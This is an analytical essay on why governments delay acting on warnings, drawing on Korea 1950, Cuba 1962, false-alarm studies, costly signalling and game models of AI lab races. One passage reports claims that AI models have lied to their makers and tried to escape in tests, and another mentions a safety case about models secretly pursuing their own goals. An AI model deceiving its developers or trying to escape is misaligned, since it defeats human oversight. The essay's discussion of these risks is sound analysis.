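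The same government was surprised again that autumn, despite having far better evidence. By late August, American intelligence put 246,000 regular Chinese troops in Manchuria, near the Korean border. As American and allied forces drove the North Koreans back, Chinese officials warned through the Indian ambassador in Peking that they would not let American troops reach their territory. British and Dutch diplomats in Moscow passed on other messages. Acheson told the press that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness". On 12 October, CIA analysts judged intervention "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union chose global war. Chinese armies began crossing into Korea the next day. On 15 October, General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, told Truman there was little chance of a large intervention.

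American officials were right about Stalin, who on 8 October had asked Mao to avoid a large offensive against American troops. But Mao was willing to go ahead without Stalin, a possibility that American analysts kept discounting. Truman would also have had to halt a winning general to act on the Chinese warnings.

Patton (2002), a former analyst, replies in *A Personal Perspective* that Rose's account is unbalanced and unjust to the analysts of the time. CIA's *The Korean War Controversy* also defends the agency, arguing that it had given strategic warning of a possible invasion in June, though without a date or place, and that its reports on Korea did not stand out because it saw communist threats everywhere. The CIA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the point about competing threats is sound, because officials who receive similar warnings about a dozen countries cannot reinforce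 all of them.

### Whether reform can help

Governments usually reorganise their intelligence services after a surprise. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) argues that this mostly misses the cause, because major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Betts also thought the usual reforms create new errors as they cure old ones. For example, if analysts always report the worst case, leaders learn to discount what they read. Similarly, if an official has a standing duty to argue the opposite view, colleagues soon listen politely but ignore the argument.

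Betts writes that Israeli officials were unprepared for the Egyptian and Syrian attack in October 1973 largely because they disregarded fresh warning signs that contradicted finished analysis. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials made the opposite mistake, paying too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. A rule telling officials to trust raw reports would have helped in the first case and hurt in the second. Betts also examines six reforms proposed for Israel after the 1973 war, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. He finds that the United States had tried a version of each and still failed to foresee that war.

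This is a strong reason not to expect any reform to eliminate surprise, but a much weaker reason not to try to make surprise rarer. If leaders often receive correct estimates and then do nothing, the link between warning and decision is a reasonable place to start. In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, a former US intelligence officer argues that nobody is responsible for this link, because the analyst's job ends with the warning, the policymaker's begins with the decision, and no single office has the authority to turn one into the other. He wants a named official to be accountable for that step and leaders to practise it in regular exercises. Some humanitarian agencies have removed the step by releasing money automatically when a forecast passes a set level.

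His main example is Ukraine. Before February 2022 American agencies publicly and correctly predicted a Russian invasion, yet governments imposed the most consequential sanctions only after it began. The company whose intelligence team he led, by contrast, moved its people out in time. The comparison unfairly favours the company, because moving staff is cheap and easy to reverse, so even a modest probability of war justifies it. Governments also hoped that the threat of sanctions would deter Russia, and a government that carries out such a threat early has less left to threaten with, so some of the delay he criticises was probably deliberate.

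In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein offers a reason why even an official who is responsible for a decision may wait. He asks why established powers so often cooperate with rising ones that later threaten them. Trade and diplomatic help from the rising state bring benefits now, while the danger is distant and depends on intentions that may not have formed yet. Leaders with short time horizons take the benefits and leave the problem to their successors. His cases include Europe's dealings with Imperial Germany and Britain's with the rising United States. Postponing confrontation turned out well for Britain, because the United States never became the enemy that Britain might have armed against.

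Frontier AI closely fits the pattern Edelstein describes. It quickly brings a government investment, tax revenue and military uses, while restrictions that would reduce a later danger have immediate drawbacks. Elections every four or five years add to the incentive to delay. However, Edelstein's theory concerns rivalry between states, and a government can control a company on its own territory in ways it cannot control a foreign power.

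### Getting used to slow change

Psychologists have studied how well individuals notice a change when nothing is at stake politically. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Cade Massey and George Wu showed people a series of balls drawn from two containers, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. Every series began with the mostly red container, and each draw carried a fixed chance of a permanent switch to the mostly blue one. Participants knew this chance and the mix of balls in each container. After each draw they estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and Massey and Wu compared these estimates with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule.

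If the chance of a switch is 2% per draw, and one container is 60% red and the other 60% blue, a blue first ball should raise the estimated probability of a switch to only about 3%. If the chance is 20%, and one container is 90% red and the other 90% blue, the same ball should raise the estimate to about 69%. People did not adjust enough between such settings. They overreacted when switches were rare and the draws uninformative, and underreacted when switches were common and the draws informative. Massey and Wu call this "system neglect" because people focus on the signal and give too little weight to the process that produces it.

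Governments have a harder task than these participants because nobody tells them the odds. The result also does not support a general rule that officials underreact. A ministry watching AI models improve every few months on clear-cut tests is in the setting where participants reacted too little. If it is instead looking for a rare and catastrophic change behind a few ambiguous laboratory incidents, it is closer to the setting where they reacted too much.

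In *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change*, Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) combined over two billion social media posts from the continental United States with local temperature records to measure how much people talked about the weather. People commented on an unusual temperature at first, but much less after it had recurred for a few years. They seemed to judge what was normal from roughly the previous two to eight years. Their posts still became more negative in extreme temperatures, so the weather still bothered them even after they had stopped remarking on it.

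Officials can consult charts going back decades instead of relying on memory, so the study applies to them mainly through the public, whose interest affects what politicians spend time on. The forgetting it measured is also too slow for the finding to carry over well to AI. With a four-month doubling time, people who compared today's models with those of two years ago would be astonished. Steady releases would hide such rapid progress only if people reset their idea of normal within months. They may well do so with software they use every day, but Moore and colleagues did not measure this.

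One remedy is to present a gradual change as a yes-or-no outcome. In *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change* (2025), Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed some participants a graph of a town's winter temperatures over several decades and others a graph of whether its lake froze each winter. Both graphs reflected the same warming. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change higher. In one version, they rated it about 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. Across the experiments, the gap was 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Further tests suggested that the yes-or-no display works by creating the illusion of a sudden shift.

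For a government, the equivalent would be a chart of whether any model has yet broken into a defended network unaided, instead of a rising average score. Such a chart might get more attention in a briefing, though the experiments measured ratings on a scale, not decisions with real consequences. A serious disadvantage is that the chart would hide the trend until the first "yes", just as a yearly record of whether a lake froze shows no change while the winters grow milder but the lake still freezes. By the first "yes", the time to decide may have passed.

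*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the strongest version of the argument that gradual progress dulls alarm. Fifteen years ago, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI system lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". The supplement argues that each slightly more serious attempt will be old news, and that there may never be an unmistakable alarm before it is too late.

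People may also react little to these incidents because the evidence is weak, as the supplement partly concedes. The incidents it describes happened in a small fraction of trials, often in contrived situations where the model may have been playing a role, and a sensible official would give such evidence little weight. This explanation can be tested against numbness, because people who are growing numb should react less to each new incident of the same severity, while those discounting weak evidence should react more as incidents move from the laboratory to real networks.

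The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives the numbness argument some support. The underlying technology was only modestly better than what developers could already use, and people who had used each previous version were less surprised. But most of the public had not followed the earlier versions and saw the progress all at once. Governments soon founded AI safety institutes and held an international summit.

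### When a shock leads to an agreement

A sudden shock might therefore end the delay, as it did for Truman. Chatham House (2026) observes that lasting international rules seldom come from foresight and more often follow a breakdown, such as the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or the financial crisis of 2007–08. But many shocks lead to nothing of the kind. The AI governance researcher Ben Norman compared several and found that an alarming event is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions hold:

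- a competent institution already exists that can bring states together;
- the cause of the event is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the main governments' interests point the same way;
- a workable solution is ready.

Chernobyl met all five. Fallout from the April 1986 explosion reached Scandinavia within two days, and nobody could doubt where it came from. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had experts whom both sides trusted, and states agreed on two binding conventions within five months. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had frightened Americans badly, but it released little radiation and harmed no other country. That accident changed American regulation but produced no treaty.

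Covid-19 did vastly more harm than either accident, yet states argued over its origin. The pandemic agreement they reached in 2025 took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement, and does not include the United States. Chatham House supports part of Norman's account, since it also attributes successful reforms after crises to existing institutions and aligned incentives.

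Norman offers the conditions as a rough guide, and the cases do not fit them perfectly. States signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that those chemicals caused the hole over Antarctica, so clear attribution cannot be necessary. Nobody can say how much each condition matters, because the cases are few and the conditions overlap. The conditions also apply to agreements between states, and a single government can act without most of the five.

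After a large failure in a banking or power network, investigators might struggle to separate the AI model's behaviour from the choices of its operator or an attacker, and no international body has the standing in AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in nuclear power. Officials may also respond to a disaster with a policy they already favoured, even if it is the wrong one. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the shock of the September 2001 attacks to do it, though that government was largely unrelated to the attacks. Similarly, if a terrorist made a pathogen with AI, companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

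### False alarms and justified delay

Officials also ignore warnings because earlier ones proved wrong. The Israeli command considered an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October, but no attack came in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his intelligence officers and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them. He was right in October but could not persuade his colleagues. Betts reports this from a private communication with Michael Handel, so it is second-hand. Israel's preparations in May may have deterred an attack, in which case Elazar lost credibility even though the warning had worked.

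Better data exist for weather warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in places with different records of false warnings. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter. The effect will not be the same size for cabinets, because households hear many tornado warnings and a cabinet may receive only one or two about a given weapons programme. But a cabinet may also remember a single embarrassing mistake for much longer.

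Acting on a false alarm can do direct harm and make waiting look wiser in hindsight. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. It stopped the programme when some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness. The head of the federal disease control agency, who had recommended the programme, lost his job soon afterwards.

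The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes (2001 and 2013), is the fullest attempt to weigh false alarms against the harm caused by delay. Most of its cases are delays. For instance, a British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined the complaint that precaution leads to needless regulation. They reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found only four that were: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, and fears in the early 1970s of a new epidemic of corn blight.

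Hansen and Tickner started from accusations, so four in 88 measures how often critics were right to call an alarm false, not how often alarms are false. An alarm that faded without complaint would not appear in their count. They also declined to call an alarm false while the science was unsettled, which is reasonable but keeps the number low. And governments could usually tighten or relax the environmental rules in these cases as evidence came in, which is not true of a war. Still, the study undermines the common assumption that needless precaution is as well documented as harmful delay.

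Betts repeats a story about a retired British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right about 96% of the time, but a precaution against world war would still have been worth taking every year if it cost less than about 4% of the loss it averted. He was right to wait for better evidence before taking any more expensive precaution.

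Truman's officials had less to gain by waiting in June 1950. No scheduled inspection or test would settle the question, and their estimate was based on information that was five weeks old.

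## How reassuring statements delay a response

Suppose a government suspects that a neighbour's new building is a weapons plant, and the neighbour's foreign ministry says it is a civilian research centre. This answer should lower the government's estimate of how likely a weapons plant is only to the extent that the ministry would be likelier to give it if the building were harmless. But a dishonest ministry hiding a weapons plant would almost certainly give the same answer as an honest one with nothing to hide. If the answer is equally likely either way, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the government should not change its estimate.

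### What a denial is worth

Suppose a government puts the probability that a rival has a secret programme at 5%. Each month's evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, and ministers will act when the probability reaches 50%. The odds start at 1 to 19, so they must grow nineteenfold, which they do by month 8. In month 4 the rival denies having a programme. If every innocent state would issue a denial, and so would 90% of guilty ones, officials should multiply the odds by 0.9. Officials who find the rival persuasive multiply them by 0.2 instead, which would be right only if just 20% of guilty states would issue a denial.

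| Month | Probability with no denial | With the denial counted correctly (odds × 0.9) | With the denial trusted too much (odds × 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% | 19% | 5% |
| 7 | 47% | 45% | 15% |
| 8 | 57% | 55% | 21% |
| 11 | 82% | 80% | 48% |
| 12 | 87% | 86% | 58% |

The denial delays a response only if officials trust it too much. In that case, it cancels four months of evidence, and they act in month 12, when the correct probability is 86%. The same mistake causes a longer delay when evidence comes in slowly. If each month multiplied the odds by only 1.2, the government would need almost nine months of evidence to offset it.

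A rival that repeats the same denial every month tells the government nothing new, but officials may treat each repetition as new evidence. If other evidence raises the odds that the denial is false by half each month, and officials cut those odds by a third after each denial, their estimate will never rise and they will never act.

A refusal to deny having a programme can be much more informative than a denial. Suppose 98 out of 100 innocent states would deny having one, and 88 out of 100 guilty states would too. A guilty state is then about 0.9 times as likely as an innocent one to issue a denial, but six times as likely to refuse. The second ratio would be much lower for a state that declines to comment on anything secret.

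Even a sincere reassurance is uninformative if the speaker has no way of knowing whether it is true. A company spokesman may believe that a new AI model cannot help anyone build a weapon, but if nobody has tested the model for this, he would say the same thing whether or not it could.

### How a statement holds up action

A reassuring statement can delay action in at least six ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

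1. It lowers the estimate, as in the table. The historical evidence for this is fairly good, because leaders have changed their minds about a rival after personal assurances.
2. It gives cover to officials who would bear the cost of acting. An official who doubts the denial can still cite it in a meeting. George and Holl's finding that recognition depends on what officials stand to lose supports this indirectly, but nobody has counted how often it happens.
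3. It starts a new waiting period, since a promise has to be given time to be kept or broken. This is mainly inference, though the Munich agreement of September 1938 fits it. Hitler had said he had no further territorial demands in Europe, and Britain waited to see until his troops entered Prague the following March.
4. It divides allies. Suppose one ally in the worked example values the denial correctly and the other cuts the odds to a fifth. If sanctions need both, they will start in month 12, because the more trusting ally sets the date. This too is inference.
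5. It moves the question from capability to intent. In the early 1990s the press reported that Algeria had built a reactor with Chinese help. Nobody disputed that the reactor existed, but the State Department concluded that it lacked the information to say whether Algeria had decided on a military programme. The documents show officials stuck on the question of intent, though not that a statement by Algeria put them there.
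6. It makes later action look like an accusation of lying. Before the denial, a request for inspections is routine. Afterwards it implies that the foreign minister did not tell the truth, and diplomats may hesitate to make it. This is plausible, but it is also inference.

The delays can add up. A government may spend four months correcting an estimate it lowered too far, then several more persuading an ally that still believes the denial.

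### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a similar distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, he separated signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", from indices, which are too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. A state's speech about peace is a signal in Jervis's sense, while the size of its army is closer to an index. Scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals.

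A reassuring gesture is credible only if a dishonest sender would lose more by making it than an honest one. Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a useful gesture is one a trustworthy state would be willing to make and an untrustworthy one would be afraid to. Suppose being believed is worth 10 units to the neighbour, because it avoids sanctions. An innocent neighbour that admits inspectors loses 2 units in secrets and pride, so it gains 8 overall. A guilty neighbour loses the same 2 units and also runs an 80% risk of exposure, which would lose it another 30. It would end up 16 units worse off on average, so it should keep the inspectors out.

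The expense of a reassuring gesture doesn't by itself show that a government is innocent. If the neighbour held a peace conference that cost 5 units, it would come out 5 units ahead whether it was innocent or guilty.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines four ways to make a signal costly, as part of a study of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival.

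| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A treaty with set penalties for a breach |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens later | Civilian power stations that a weapons programme would not need |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, while the promise lasts | Inspectors who live on the site |
| Reducible costs | At once, with a chance to recover some of the money | A deposit that a third party returns over years of compliance |

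Patell and Guest identify two difficulties in reassuring rivals about a capability that is still growing. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would deter a state today may seem trivial once it has overwhelming power, so an aggressive state can behave well until then. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change as governments and the people in them change. A rival can learn little from a president's promise today about what a president with far more power will want in ten years. Voters are also unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seems to gain by it.

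They are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that is uncertain, as real rivals are. A rival that doubts whether such power is possible needs only enough reassurance to keep its estimate of the danger below the level at which it would go to war.

Cheap talk can also be informative, particularly when both parties want the same thing. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, have good reason to signal truthfully which way they will turn. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows with a formal model that even statements between adversaries can change how each judges the other's intentions. States that come to see another as hostile often arm, find allies or strike first. Others therefore have a reason to take a threat seriously, because making it can harm the state that issues it, while a denial usually carries no such risk. When the Shah of Iran said in 1974 that his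 country would certainly have nuclear weapons, he caused alarm abroad because most leaders in his position would have denied it.

### How leaders and analysts read the signs

Leaders and their intelligence services often look at different evidence when they judge an adversary's intentions. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) compares their judgments in three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union during the collapse of détente, the Reagan administration's view of it at the end of the Cold War, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany before 1939. The 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports Yarhi-Milo used strongly support her selective attention thesis, that each group notices the kind of evidence that suits its position and habits. They give mixed support to two rival explanations, one that observers judge an adversary by its behaviour and another that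 they judge it by its military capabilities.

According to a *Q&A* in Princeton Alumni Weekly, leaders rely heavily on vivid information such as one-to-one meetings and often ignore their own experts, while intelligence analysts pay more attention to factors such as military capability. Leaders are therefore more likely than analysts to be swayed by an assurance given in person. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler was a man who would keep his word. Reagan also came to trust an adversary, Mikhail Gorbachev, after a series of summits, and his trust turned out to be largely justified. Personal impressions can make a leader too trusting or too suspicious, and an analyst who focuses on military capability can miss a change in the policy behind it.

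In an unpublished conference paper, *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2015) tested whether costly signals reassure other states about nuclear programmes. He used data from 1945 to 2000 on about thirty countries that could enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, the two routes to a bomb. If costly signals work, countries that had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections, should have faced fewer military disputes started by their neighbours or the major powers. In the raw figures, they were about 40% less likely to be targets. Countries with large civilian nuclear industries were also less likely to be targets, while those whose leaders had publicly promised to build a bomb were about twice as likely.

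None of these relationships remained statistically significant once Fuhrmann allowed for trade, distance, past conflicts and other factors. Whether the country's leader had once been a rebel did matter, which he takes as a sign that governments judge the person more than the signal. These null results are weak evidence against costly signals, because most military disputes have nothing to do with nuclear plants, and a government can believe that a neighbour wants a bomb without threatening that neighbour. Some individual cases suggest that costly signals can reassure other governments. Many observers in Moscow and Washington thought the question of a West German bomb was settled when Bonn ratified the treaty in 1975.

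### When to believe a reassurance

After the five reports, the government in the example puts the probability of a weapons programme at about 60%. The neighbour then invites inspectors. Suppose 90 out of 100 innocent governments would do so, compared with 15 out of 100 guilty ones. The invitation then divides the odds of a weapons programme by six, which lowers the probability to about 20%. This is still above the example's 5% threshold for sanctions, so the invitation alone should not persuade the government to drop them. If the inspectors find nothing, and a guilty neighbour had only a one in twenty chance of passing, the probability falls to about 1% and sanctions are no longer justified.

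A reassurance is therefore credible to the extent that it would have been dangerous for a guilty party to give. It also has to address the question at issue. A tour of one building is good evidence about that building, but not about the rest of the country, and a pledge never to use a capability is not evidence that the capability is absent. An old pledge is weaker evidence than an old inspection report, because intentions can change faster than equipment. The report also becomes less reliable each month that construction continues.

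The value of a reassuring statement as evidence also depends on the circumstances in which it is made. In late 2002 Iraq declared that it had no weapons of mass destruction and let inspectors back in. Because it did so under threat of invasion, these steps were weak evidence of its intentions, since a government with weapons to hide might have done the same. The inspectors' findings were much better evidence. In October 2002 American intelligence had judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. By March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. There was no such programme. Officials did have reason to doubt the agency's findings, because Iraq had lied for years and the agency had missed its secret programme before 1991. That justified giving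 the findings less weight, but it did not justify ignoring them.

A government that disbelieves a true reassurance harms innocent people and weakens everyone's reason to give true reassurances. If innocent states face sanctions whether or not they admit inspectors, they may as well keep their secrets, and admitting inspectors no longer distinguishes honest states from dishonest ones. Fuhrmann adds that pressure on a peaceful nuclear programme can give a state a reason to turn it into a military one.

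The absence of a costly reassurance is also easy to misread. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) formally models reassurance between two groups, and in the model well-meaning members send costly reassurance only when their private experience of the other side has been alarming. If the model is right, an innocent state that sees no danger of conflict may not send any. Argentina would not ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, and many observers concluded from this that it had a nuclear weapons programme. Scholars still disagree about whether it did.

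### When the warning itself looks self-serving

A warning from an interested party has to pass the same test as a denial. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation near a trillion dollars. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) similarly observes that the industry has warned of extreme danger for years while its business grew enormously.

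A listener might reason that a company would warn of danger whether or not it believed the warning, since a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one and a general pause would preserve the leaders' advantage. But a warning can also hurt the company by frightening investors and inviting regulation. The timing of a share sale cannot show which motive was stronger. A company that delays its own profitable release gives better evidence that it believes its warning than one that asks everybody to slow down.

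The problem is worse between competitors. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes two rival AI laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. Even when the evidence shows a real and imminent danger, the two will not act together if the one receiving it suspects the other of exaggerating.

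One result of the paper's model is a "hysteresis trap", named after the physics term for a system staying in its old state after the conditions that produced it have changed. In the model, both laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk threshold for acting too high. Even a compelling warning then fails to bring about coordinated action.

The action rule shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each laboratory would lose 100 units in a catastrophe and use 10 on the safety project, and the danger would disappear if both carried the project out. If they could bind themselves to act together, they should act once the probability passes 10%. But a laboratory that acts alone also loses 30 units of market position to its rival, and it averts only half the danger because the rival's model could cause the same catastrophe. It would give up 40 units to avert a loss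 of 50, so it should wait until the probability passes 80%. At 50%, both would be better off acting together, but without a binding agreement neither acts. The figures are invented and the model is theoretical, so they can't show how high real companies set their thresholds.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that fear of losing ground drives risky behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants competed in a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. The experimenters varied how much private risk the unsafe choice could carry. Participants who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. Because a laboratory game leaves out boards, regulators and reputations, it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any prediction about companies.

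*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that a limited disaster may not slow the race between developers. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, whichever of them caused it. A frightening accident therefore raises both sides' estimate of that harm without changing the advantage of being first. If each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the accident may even speed up the race, since each becomes more anxious to finish first. The exception is an accident bad enough to make governments change the rewards, for example by making developers liable for damage. The result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, which is doubtful for companies that now share a market.

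Sharing evidence should help with at least part of the problem. Suppose both laboratories initially estimate the probability of danger at 5%, and each has private evidence that multiplies the odds by five. Each will then raise its estimate to about 21%. If their evidence is independent and they share it honestly, both should raise their estimates to about 57%.

A laboratory that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to show only its worst results. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* finds that disclosing results selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. Suppose, for example, that a test gives an alarming result for 5% of safe models. If a laboratory names one test in advance, an alarming result is at most 20 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. But if it runs 20 independent tests and reports only an alarming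 one, the rival learns much less, because 64% of safe models would produce at least one alarm. An alarm is then at most about 1.6 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. A rival that doesn't know how many tests the laboratory ran has to allow for the possibility that it ran many, even if the laboratory was honest.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the laboratory receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, for instance because it has a model of similar ability and tests that would reveal the same behaviour. A sender that exaggerates then risks being caught, whereas it could otherwise exaggerate with little risk. The paper also examines how well existing warning systems resist strategic misreporting, and proposes a simple way to score a warning. It bases the score on a published safety case about AI models that secretly pursue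 their own goals. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

If this is right, a developer well ahead of its competitors will find it hardest to convince them of new dangers, even though it is likely to see those dangers first. It could give rivals or outside testers access to its model, but this may reveal how the model works or how far ahead the developer is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk. States that discover they are far apart in capability tend to compete less, while those that discover they are close may skimp on safety to win.

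Faster checking does not always help. In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) cites a model in which two firms can each stop racing and watch whether the other has stopped. When trust is low, they always race to disaster. At an intermediate level of trust, some increases in transparency make matters worse, because a firm that can soon see whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first. Both may then wait for the other. Stopping becomes safe for each firm again only when detection is fast enough.

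## Four weapons programmes observed as they grew

In 1962 the United States could check what the Soviet Union said about Cuba by photographing the island from the air. It still found the nuclear missiles there about four weeks later than it could have. American officials had less evidence when they tried to judge whether Israel, Pakistan and Iraq were building nuclear weapons. The programmes in Israel and Pakistan were real, and the United States acted late or gave way. It later went to war with Iraq over a programme that did not exist.

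### Cuba, 1962

Soviet ships carrying arms and technicians began to reach Cuba in the last week of July 1962. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, reconstructed for the CIA's director what officials had known and when. The CIA told President Kennedy on 4 August that eleven ships were on their way, probably with arms, and on 9 August that the traffic was unprecedented. As late as 29 August, the Pentagon's intelligence agency thought the traffic probably reflected ordinary trade. That day a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed launch sites for anti-aircraft missiles in western Cuba. A second flight, on 5 September, photographed more in central Cuba.

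John McCone, the director of central intelligence, had been warning since 10 August that Moscow might install medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba, before anyone had photographed the anti-aircraft sites. He repeated the warning to Kennedy on 22 and 23 August, then left to get married and sent further warnings by cable from his honeymoon in France. *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31* quotes these cables. On 10 September he argued that such expensive anti-aircraft defences made little sense unless they were meant to keep American aircraft away while the Soviets installed an offensive weapon.

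His analysts disagreed. Moscow had supplied the same anti-aircraft missile to other friendly countries without sending nuclear missiles, so its arrival in Cuba was weak evidence that nuclear missiles would follow. Earlier U-2 flights had also disproved repeated reports of missile bases in Cuba. McCone also damaged his own case. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) reports that he followed his August warning by suggesting that the United States stage a fake attack on its own base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Fidel Castro. He was right about the nuclear missiles but partly wrong about why the defences were there, which was to protect the missiles from air attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that camouflage would hide the missiles from cameras.

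The Soviet assurances came in September. On the 4th the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the president's brother Robert that Moscow would put no offensive missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin later wrote that his government had not told him about the missiles. On the 11th Moscow declared publicly that the arms sent to Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes". President Kennedy quoted those words six weeks later in his *Radio and Television Report to the American People*. An *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian records that Khrushchev also promised in a letter to do nothing about West Berlin until after the American elections in November.

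Most officials believed the build-up was defensive. According to an intelligence estimate of 19 September, summarised in *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19*, nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage but would be incompatible with Soviet practice, because Moscow had never taken so large a risk with the United States.

Flights over Cuba had meanwhile become harder to arrange. A U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August, and China shot down another, flown by a Taiwanese pilot, on 8 or 9 September. On 10 September Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, called a meeting at which the CIA proposed one long flight. Dean Rusk, now secretary of state, feared that losing an aircraft over Cuba would turn opinion abroad against the United States and strengthen Americans who wanted an invasion. The group replaced the long flight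 with four short ones that did not cover the west of Cuba, two over international waters and two over small parts of Cuban territory.

The nuclear missiles were arriving about this time. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, dates the first shipment to 9 September, while *The Cuban Missile*, a CIA account, gives 15 September. Recognisable equipment reached the area around San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on 17 or 18 September, and Holland treats this as the earliest date a U-2 could have found it. A Cuban agent had already reported secret work in the mountains there, and two refugees described large missiles heading west from Havana. CIA officers thought their agency was so distrusted that they asked the Pentagon's analysts to request a U-2 flight for them.

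McCone returned in late September, and on 4 October he complained to a committee chaired by Robert Kennedy that nobody had photographed western Cuba for over a month. On 9 October the committee recommended a single flight over the west, although an air force colonel put the chance of losing the aircraft at one in six. The president approved the flight, and a U-2 made it on 14 October. The next day, analysts identified medium-range missiles in its photographs.

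### What delayed the discovery in Cuba

The assurances explain little of this delay. Officials cut back the flights on 10 September, a day before the public Soviet statement, and Rusk and Bundy objected on diplomatic grounds. The estimate of 19 September mentions the Soviet statement only for its political effect in Cuba and Latin America, and its doubts are based on past Soviet caution. The assurances may have contributed indirectly, by giving officials who believed them less reason to risk a pilot. *Telegram 73741 from McCone, September 6* reports that on 5 September, the day after Dobrynin spoke to Robert Kennedy, Rusk told Latin American ambassadors he had the impression that Moscow did not want Cuba as a base.

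The flight records make it possible to roughly divide up the 27 days between 18 September and 15 October. *Memorandum from McCone, February 27* includes a background paper that lists the weather and what happened to each planned mission.

| Period | Days | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18–26 September | 8 | Cloud over much of Cuba |
| 26 September–9 October | 13 | Approved flights stayed away from the west |
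| 9–14 October | 5 | Cloud, and training for a new pilot |
| 14–15 October | 1 | Processing and reading the film |

Caution over flights probably explains at most thirteen days of the delay. Skies were clear over eastern Cuba on 26 September, but they may not have been clear over the west. The CIA's proposal of 10 September would have covered only the centre and east, so even without Rusk's objections the next flight would have missed San Cristóbal. But splitting one mission into four meant waiting for good weather four times, and Kennedy expected the CIA to finish the approved flights before it asked for new ones.

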